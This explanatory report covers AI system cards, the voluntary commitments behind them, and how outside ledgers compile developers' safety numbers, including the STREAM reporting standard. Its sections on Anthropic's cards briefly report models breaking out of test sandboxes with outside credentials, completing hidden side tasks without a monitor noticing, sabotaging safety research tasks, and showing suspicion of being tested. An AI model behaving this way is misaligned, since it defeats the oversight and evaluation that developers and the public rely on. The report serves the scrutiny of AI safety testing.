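# AI system cards and the third-party ledgers that collect developers' safety numbers

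## What system cards are, what developers promised to publish, and what a ledger is

A system card is a document in which the developer of an AI model reports the model's safety test results and describes the safeguards around it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build highly capable models publish these cards, usually at release, and some developers still use the older name "model card". Typical tests measure how much a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, or how well it can break into computer systems. A safety number is a quantitative result from such a test, tied to a named model. It counts as self-reported if the model's developer published it, even if someone else ran the test.

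Each developer chooses its own tests and layout, so anyone who wants to compare two models has to find the figures in two long documents. Several outside groups do this for everyone else, copying the published results into a public record called a ledger. They note when a developer published no results, and they don't rerun the tests. A ledger's usefulness depends on the documents it draws from, which grew out of a proposal with rather different aims.

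### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record. They had systems such as face detectors and comment filters in mind. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered errors like these only after the products were in use.

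Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a model card report accuracy by group and by combinations of groups, because a model can do well on women overall and on dark-skinned people overall and still do badly on dark-skinned women. The card would also give the model's version and date, its intended uses, the uses it was unfit for, the test data and any caveats. The paper includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that flags toxic comments.

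They conceded that developers might be unable to provide details of the training data, and that no company need reveal proprietary methods. They also expected that once cards became standard, users would compare models by their cards, a comparison the ledgers later provided.

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) widened the scope of documentation from single models to whole systems. The pilot card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta (2022) argued for looking at the whole system because one model's output feeds into other models and into a wider product, where it affects people. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on documentation for organisations that adopt AI, credits Meta with formalising the idea and argues that a card about the model alone misses part of the risk, which arises where data, model and product meet.

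In March 2023 OpenAI (2023) attached the 60-page *GPT-4 System Card* (pp. 41–100) to the technical report on GPT-4, its new language model. Most of the card concerns what people could do with the model, such as plan attacks, find illegal goods, run disinformation campaigns or get help with weapons, rather than whom a model misjudges, which had been the main subject before. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 for weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was "probably not yet". The card also covers safeguards outside the model, such as usage policies and monitoring for abuse.

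OpenAI's card contained few numbers. Much of the evidence was qualitative, and OpenAI said it had cherry-picked the sample outputs to illustrate particular harms. It also warned that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably shaped what they looked for. The card did not cover custom fine-tuning or image inputs. It still set the pattern of describing dangerous capabilities, outside testers and safeguards in one document, written by the company with the most to gain from a good result.

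### What goes into one safety number

In a safety evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks or requests and score its responses. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, then used human reviewers and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to label the answers. The score was the likelihood that the model would produce the unwanted content. Other evaluations measure a skill, such as finding flaws in software, and a high score is a cause for concern.

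*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through how they word the prompts, how many attempts they allow and how much computing they let the model use. A low score on a dangerous skill can mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers gave up early. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that seven of twelve published company policies state an intention to draw out full capabilities. A higher effort setting doesn't always produce a better score. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business exercise, from "max effort" to "high effort".

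The *harness* is the software around the model during a test. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, so the model can carry out steps it could otherwise only write about. In one demonstration in the GPT-4 card, the task was to find a compound with properties similar to a given drug, alter it until no patent covered it, and buy it. The harness supplied six tools, including a literature search, a patent check and a purchasing function, and a fixed format for alternating between reasoning and tool use. The transcript ends with a purchase.

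A *snapshot* is the version of a model that was tested. OpenAI reported on two snapshots of GPT-4. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had few safety measures, while GPT-4-launch had further training to make it helpful and harmless. OpenAI often described the early version because it showed the risk with minimal safeguards. Anyone who copies a GPT-4-early result under the plain label "GPT-4" is reporting an accurate result, but for a version the public never used.

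A *baseline* is the score of humans or earlier models on the same test. OpenAI reported that GPT-4-launch did 19 percentage points better than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one type of made-up fact and 29 points better at avoiding another. Readers can't work out from these gains alone how often GPT-4 made things up.

A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which the developer's own policy, its *safety framework*, calls for stronger safeguards. Most thresholds are described in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, as METR reproduces it, when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test score directly shows whether a model meets that description, so someone at the company has to judge from the results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes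 an outside analyst who couldn't tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice biology tests whether its model o1-preview met the company's definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

### What developers promised to publish

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) lists as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The sixth item in the White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is the closest thing to a founding promise for system cards. The companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering their safety evaluations, the limits on the model's performance, its effects on society (such as fairness and bias) and the results of adversarial testing. They could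 withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (Ayyub and Shakil, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, Reuters, 2024).

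The promise has no deadline, so a company could publish a report six months after release and still comply. It prescribes no format and no particular tests. Its scope causes more trouble than either omission, because it covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers every later model that beats GPT-4 and the other systems on the accompanying list. If the frontier moves with the industry, a company has to publish a report only when its model beats everything on the market. The list of 2023 models favours the first reading, but a company could argue for the second. The promise also carries no penalties. Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* calls the agreement unenforceable, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* notes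 that it leaves open who would hold the companies accountable.

The second set of promises came from the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. They include all seven companies from July 2023, Cohere and IBM from the September group, and seven new companies: xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

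The signatories' firm obligation in Seoul was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds, explain how the company chose them, and say what it would do on reaching one, up to not developing or releasing the model. AGORA's archived full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions reports on individual models only in its preamble, where the signatories affirm current best practices, including public reporting of capabilities and limitations. They also promised to be public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself. The text defines "frontier AI" as models that match or exceed the most advanced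 ones, which again leaves developers to decide which models qualify. This agreement is also voluntary and contains no penalty.

Only some signatories met the commitment that had a deadline. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, listed twelve of the twenty signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not set out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

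### Three disputed releases in 2025

Google strained the reporting norm in 2025 by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results for the model. Transformer noted the defence that the White House commitments never required a report on the day of release, and accepted that Google may not have broken its word. It objected that people were using the model during those weeks while nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had tested it for dangerous capabilities. That objection seems right, because a report that arrives weeks later does little for someone who has already been using the model.

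OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Whether it had promised one depends on how the scope clause is read, and the White House text doesn't settle that. If the clause's threshold rises as stronger models are released, a company that already has a stronger model on the market doesn't have to publish a report for a weaker one. If the threshold is fixed at the models of 2023, any significant release that outperforms them needs a report, even if better models already exist.

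The third disputed release was xAI's Grok 4. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, so only the looser Seoul commitments applied. These describe reports on individual models as a best practice and set no deadline for them.

None of the three cases is a clear breach, but that is due more to how the promises were drafted than to how the companies behaved. The norm was strong enough that outsiders noticed and complained when a card was late or missing, but it gave them no way to make a company publish one.

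### The cards of 2026

At least some companies' cards have since grown much longer. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive entry for Anthropic's card of 9 June 2026, lists the card at 319 pages, more than five times the length of the GPT-4 card. A July 2026 post gives the same figure, as well as 77 pages for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card and 26 for Google's Gemini 3 card. These counts are all second-hand, and each applies only to one dated version because developers revise cards after publication.

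A card's length is a poor guide to how much safety evidence it contains. The 319 pages cover two models, and some of them report tests of general ability. A developer can also spread its evidence over several documents. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers readers to a separate Risk Report of August 2026 for the reasoning behind one of its main conclusions.

Anthropic's newer system cards report an overall judgement of risk along with the test scores, so someone who copied only the scores would miss changes in that judgement. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

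Anthropic also publishes cards for its less capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5, which the company says does not advance its capability frontier (*System Card*, 30 June 2026). OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1. Both choices can be defended under the voluntary commitments, although laws such as California's SB 53 have begun to limit that choice for the largest developers.

The Fable 5 card opens with a changelog, which is a useful novelty. Besides the Vending-Bench correction, it records that on 11 June Anthropic corrected the labels on figures in three sections, which had read "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anyone who had copied those figures on the first day had results under the wrong model's name, and would find out only by going back to the card.

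### What a ledger does

Suppose a developer reports in its system card that its model complied with 3 of 100 harmful requests. An outside group can do four different things with that result.

A group that keeps a ledger can copy a figure, such as 3%, from a developer's system card into a table beside the model's name, ideally with the snapshot, the harness and the date of the card. The entry is only as reliable as the developer's test and the group's transcription. Readers may compare two entries in the same column, but if one developer allowed a single attempt per request and the other allowed ten, the difference may come entirely from the testing.

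A ledger can also show what a developer hasn't published. If a developer has published no figure for a test, the group compiling the ledger leaves the cell empty or marks it "not reported". These gaps are informative, and developers have little reason to collect them, but they are easy to misread. The developer may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, which both sets of commitments allow in some circumstances, or may have published the result in a document the group overlooked. METR's index of safety frameworks handles this well for policies. It lists the companies that have published nothing, and it describes what IBM and Samsung did publish rather than marking each one yes or no.

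The group that keeps a ledger can score the disclosure, giving the developer credit for publishing the result and explaining the method. This score would be the same if the model had complied with 30 requests out of 100, so a dangerous model can score high if its developer is open about the danger. Some scores combine openness with judgements about a company's safety practices, so readers have to look up the weights to know what the total means.

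The group can instead run the test again, sending its own hundred requests to the model and getting, say, 5%. This result doesn't depend on the developer's word, and if the group tests several models in the same way, the figures are comparable. A record of such results is an independent tracker rather than a ledger. However, an outsider usually gets the released product with its safeguards on, whereas the developer can also test a version like GPT-4-early to see what the model does without them.

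The distinction is between activities, and one organisation can do several of them. METR keeps an index of other companies' policies, and it also tested Anthropic's 5.1 models. Anthropic reported in its system card that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. METR's testing is outside evidence, but Anthropic published the result in its own words, so a ledger that copies it from the card is copying a self-reported result.

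## How developers produce and publish a safety number: Anthropic's system card and OpenAI's results pages

Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 gives enough detail for a reader to trace a safety number from test to publication. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose filters block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

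| Part of the card | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 11–13 | Training data, usage policy, which versions Anthropic tested |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 14–44 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, overall alignment risk |
| Cyber | 45–58 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, strength of the filters |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful and harmless requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
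| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of the model as an agent, resistance to hidden instructions |
| Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Deception, honesty, evasion of oversight |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | Interviews with the model, its preferences and apparent distress |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | Coding, science, office work and other general skills |
| Appendix | from 206 | Interview questions, a list of blocked websites |

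In the system card's chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, Anthropic draws conclusions from the scores. About a fifth of the card covers general ability.

### Two harmlessness rates for one model

Anthropic tests how the model handles plainly harmful requests by sending it single prompts from 16 areas of its usage policy, in seven languages. The harmless response rate is the share of prompts for which the model's answer didn't help with the harm. Fable 5.1 has two such rates, 94.67% and 99.53%.

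Both rates come from the final snapshot. Anthropic got the lower rate through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). It got the higher rate with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer chat site, which includes safety instructions. Neither test included the filters and monitoring that surround the released product. The model gave about 5.3 harmful answers per 100 requests through the API and about 0.5 with the claude.ai prompt. A ledger with a single cell per model has room for only one of these results.

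The labels are confusing. Anthropic says at the start of the chapter that, where the difference matters, "Mythos 5.1" means the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means claude.ai. But the table gives both rates in one row, under Fable 5.1.

Anthropic uses its own earlier models as the baseline. Mythos 5 scored 97.09% through the API, so the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled in the next model, from 2.9% to 5.3%. Scores are comparable only within one card, because Anthropic routinely updates the test and a new card's figures for earlier models differ from those in the models' own cards.

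Anthropic says most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Claude Opus 5, comes from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the actual request but then give practical details about something related. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted them as failures. How much the decline matters depends on how bad the answers were, and the card gives only one paraphrased example. Anthropic refers readers to its Opus 5 card for more on the method.

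The model refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects that Anthropic sent through the API, which was the best result in the table. A model that refuses less will tend to do well on this test and badly on the test of harmful requests, so a ledger should list both results.

Anthropic gives oddly different margins of error for the two models, ±0.73 percentage points for Fable 5.1 through the API and ±0.20 for Mythos 5. If both are ordinary sampling errors, Fable 5.1's rate is based on about a seventh as many responses, since margins shrink with the square root of the sample size. Anthropic may also have calculated the margins differently. Either way, the fall of 2.4 points is too large to be due to chance.

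Scores for longer conversations are much less precise. In these tests, another Claude model follows a script from Anthropic's policy experts and plays a user who tries to steer the conversation towards harm. The score is the share of conversations that the tested model handles properly throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60% (±14) through the API, Mythos 5 scored 54% (±14) and Opus 5 scored 69% (±9). These margins are too wide to rank the three models. The claude.ai system prompt had a clear effect, raising Fable 5.1's score to 94%.

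### A virology score

Anthropic's biological tests measure how much the model could do if its safeguards failed. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), is a set of multiple-choice questions with images from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, well above the 0.221 at which Anthropic considers a score notable, which is the average for human experts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also scored well above that threshold, so it no longer distinguishes recent models from one another.

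Anthropic's system card is unclear about which snapshot scored 0.58. Anthropic writes in the summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it writes that several scores on this group of tests come from an earlier "helpful-only" version, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. The later statement is more specific and presumably correct, so anyone who filled in a ledger's snapshot column from the summary could easily get it wrong.

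Anthropic had also changed the test's software so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so their order reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic says it doesn't consider these shifts meaningful. That seems right, and if so, a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two companies' models isn't meaningful either.

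### How scores become a judgement

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

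The CB-1 results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. On a test of designing DNA that evades synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, while Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern" was all ten. These results didn't decide the outcome, because Anthropic already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, thinks the new one is generally more capable, and has the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic admits in the chapter that it can't say with full confidence whether the model passes, although the summary states the finding more flatly. Lower scores would probably have changed nothing, which is tolerable because the error would be on the side of caution.

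Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, although the model scored high on the automated tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied one test, in which the model predicts how well RNA sequences work and then designs better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and it graded the model's eight attempts with the same rubric. Mythos 5.1 passed the first of Anthropic's two marks, the 75th percentile of the human scores, and Anthropic concludes that it matches the top performers in that job market. The model also passed the mark on a test about virus shells. Anthropic calls each of these tests a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator, so high scores on them could not by themselves establish that the model had reached CB-2.

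The negative answer came from experts who worked with the model and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, one of the three chemists gave it a 0, and nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found that the model rarely had new ideas, built on a user's weak plan instead of challenging it, sometimes misreported what papers had found, and designed experiments that ignored the limits of the laboratory.

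Some evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In a planning exercise with Frontier Design Group, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. That is uncomfortably close to the description of CB-2, though the specialists caught details that the model missed. The experts also mostly used the helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspects is somewhat weaker in these respects than the released model. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence.

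Anthropic doesn't commit to a score that would have changed its CB-2 verdict. The closest it comes is a rating of 4, which might have. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new card in his newsletter, thezvi, agreed with the CB-2 decision in a later card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, but also complained that he couldn't tell what score would have reversed it.

Elsewhere in the 5.1 card, the helpful-only version of the model did score in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Those objections are fair, but the test was already designed around simulated people before the model took it, and it's hard to see what the range was for if reaching it settles nothing.

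Anthropic's rating of alignment risk is even less closely tied to test scores. In July 2026 Anthropic still rated this risk "very low" for Fable 5, as it noted in the Opus 5 card. It raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report, after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The 5.1 card keeps the rating at "low" despite a more concerning result on LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times better at this than Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic kept the rating partly because it now uses a stronger model as the monitor.

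Better test results didn't change the rating either. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic again rated the risk low. It had a reason not to rely on the improvement, since suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the 5.2 models' output than in that of other recent Claude models. It may well be correct to give real incidents more weight than tests.

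### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second condition, the 5.1 card reports that Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and didn't find one.

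Anthropic estimates the pace of progress with an index called AECI, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one figure per model. A steeper line through its best models over time means faster progress. In September, Anthropic read the recent scores as a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, after which progress had returned to the old pace. It concluded in the Mythos 5.2 card, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that the scores now better fit a change of slope, which means a lasting speed-up.

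METR, the non-profit evaluator, had reached a similar conclusion days earlier. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their report on 5 November. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). An earlier Anthropic card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate, which was that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the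 use of AI.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can't reconcile these figures with its verdict on Mythos 5.2. According to his review, the card estimates the acceleration at 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits of the index gave a result of 2 or more. Yet Anthropic wrote that it believed internal use of the model did not speed up its research by a factor of 2. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also thought, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold had been crossed.

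Anthropic has a reasonable case. Its threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, which accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, or about 0.7. That gives a pace of 1.7 times the old one. METR's figure also describes a whole company with stronger models in-house, while the card covers a single model. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate refers to an internal model called Model 4, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the older Model 3. Anthropic also listed ways Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's human researchers. Mowshowitz replies that these shortcomings look easy to overcome and that the two models are close in ability.

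The estimates leave open whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the AI research threshold, because the best ones fall just short of 2 and their intervals extend above it. Anthropic couldn't rule out a crossing but treated the model as if it hadn't crossed. It did the opposite on CB-1, where it treated its models as if they had crossed the threshold even though it couldn't say so with confidence. Mowshowitz is right that this difference needs explaining.

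A day after the release, however, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that the company as a whole had met the threshold. Its policy applies where it would "observe or expect" a given acceleration, and it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Mowshowitz thinks the current models qualify as well. Anyone who had copied "threshold not reached" from the system card into a ledger would have needed to correct the entry within a day, using the S-1.

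Critics had challenged Anthropic's reasoning on this threshold before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion on AI research, partly because a staff survey with a small sample and loose questions was weak evidence. In another survey, reported in April, staff put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about four times. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, on the ground that a fortyfold speed-up of labour would do far more than double the pace. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff were reporting a gain of about 12 times and progress had nearly doubled. So either the staff reports or Anthropic's conversion from productivity to progress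 must be badly wrong. METR regards the October reports as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report. METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most useful, according to Infobae. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. METR had seen both the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,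 research group says*. The 5.1 card bases its own conclusion about this threshold on the August report.

METR had doubts about its own figure too. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Refitting the index on different sets of benchmarks, as Anthropic does, shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters but can't reveal an error that all the benchmarks share.

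### What outsiders could rerun

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined the earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four older Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did no testing of its own. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings.

The centre found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API. When Simula published its summary, outsiders couldn't run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with an American export-control order. In normal times, outsiders can rerun only public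 tests on public versions of a model, at an affordable cost. If the VCT score for Mythos 5.1 came from the helpful-only version, outsiders can't reproduce it, because Anthropic hasn't released that version.

CAISS also objected to how Anthropic presented bad results. The card included a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also less resistant to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads) and handled self-harm less well. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but quietly and under a reassuring headline, according to Simula. A ledger can present such results more plainly than the card does, because it lists the figures in a table without a headline that softens them.

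Two further complaints concerned Anthropic alone. One was that it had stopped disclosing certain details about test material that had got into its training data. The other was that it had added, without telling users, a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks. An outsider who reruns a test and gets a lower score then can't tell whether Anthropic's figure was wrong or the safeguard lowered the result. CAISS found similar transparency problems at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with telling readers more than either company did about competitors' models and contaminated tests.

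### OpenAI's hub and its addenda

In May 2025 OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page it could update, which showed safety test scores for several of its models side by side. The tests measured whether a model refuses to produce harmful content, whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards), how often it makes up facts, and whether it follows the developer's instructions over a user's when they conflict. A system card describes a model at launch, and OpenAI presented the hub as a place to report later changes. The hub included only some of the company's safety tests. GPT-4.1, which never got a system card, appeared there about a month after its release.

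A page like this is useful to a reader who wants the current figure, but less useful to a ledger, because a new score can overwrite the old one. The old score is then lost unless somebody saved a copy.

The front page of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, where the company currently publishes this material, lists documents rather than scores. These include system cards for new models, dated updates, and addenda, which add to an earlier card without replacing it. One addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card covers an update of 29 October 2026, so the original card no longer fully describes the model people are using. Another addendum, to the GPT-6 Astra card, covers a separately named model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so anyone who counts system cards by title could record Terra as having none. A ledger keeper needs at least three documents to assemble the record for Luna: the card, a joint October update for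 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and the addendum of 29 October.

Anthropic gives each release its own card, with any corrections listed at the front, which is easier to cite.

### What happens when a test wears out

Developers also replace the tests themselves. One reason, which OpenAI gave on the hub, is saturation, meaning that older tests stop showing meaningful differences between models. How much of the old series survives depends on how the developer handles the switch.

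For the RNA task, Anthropic added new measures that separate recent models better and kept the original ones, so results can still be compared with earlier models, with its marks and with human performance. For the VCT, it printed two earlier models' scores under both versions of the software, so readers can see how much the software change alone moved them. Scores on its test of influence operations are harder to compare over time. Anthropic replaced the old set with sixteen new scenarios, each of which produces ten conversations, and now counts partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful. A lower score on the new test could therefore mean a worse model or stricter grading. If a ledger lists old and new scores in one column, it will show a change that may come only from the new test.

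Anthropic has dropped some tests, including older automated ones that scored each model's AI research skill. After recent models passed the highest human baselines on many of these tests, Anthropic stopped treating the results as a significant part of its decision, and it didn't run the tests on Mythos 5.1. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, together with the AECI trend and internal measures of research speed, many of which it redacts from the public risk report.

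## A reporting standard: STREAM for chemical and biological tests

Anthropic failed to report clearly which snapshot scored 0.58 in virology and what result would have reversed the CB-2 verdict. A few more sentences in its card could have settled both questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025, proposed a standard for reporting such details. STREAM applies to system cards, which the paper calls model reports, and for now covers only tests of chemical and biological capability.

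The eight authors include staff from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, a research group on AI policy. They started from an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight. Three lead authors each extended it separately, based on gaps they had noticed in recent reports, and then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a late draft on two real reports, and the authors reworded criteria that proved unclear.

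STREAM is meant to add little work to what a rigorous test already takes, and criteria that reviewers thought too sensitive were changed or dropped. This makes the standard easier for companies to adopt, but it probably requires somewhat less than an outsider would like.

STREAM starts with chemistry and biology because national security and law enforcement bodies have long studied their misuse, and because developers seem to agree more about thresholds there than in other areas. The first version is limited to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and doesn't fully cover red teaming or uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. STREAM predicts that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

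Under STREAM, the information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Readers then don't have to assemble one result from several documents.

### What a report must state

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and merging the alternatives leaves 23.

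The three criteria on threat relevance cover how the test relates to a danger. The report has to state what skill the test measures, who might misuse that skill and for what, so that nobody takes a good score in general virology as evidence about weapons. It also has to state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the skill, and whether the developer chose them before seeing the results. This matters because a model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the skill, but one that passes may still be of little use in a laboratory. The report should also include a sample question and answer and state how typical they are, because a benchmark's title can make it sound harder or more dangerous than it is.

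Nine criteria cover how the test works: the number of questions, their format, the scoring, and who wrote and checked the answers. Picking one answer from five is often easier than writing one, so a score of 60% can mean different things in the two formats. Errors in the questions or answer keys can make models look less capable than they are, and may partly explain why scores levelled off well below 100% on some older biology benchmarks. For written answers, the report should describe the human graders and how far they agreed, or name the grading model and state whether anyone checked its grades. Automated graders can favour models from their own family, so unchecked grades may be too high.

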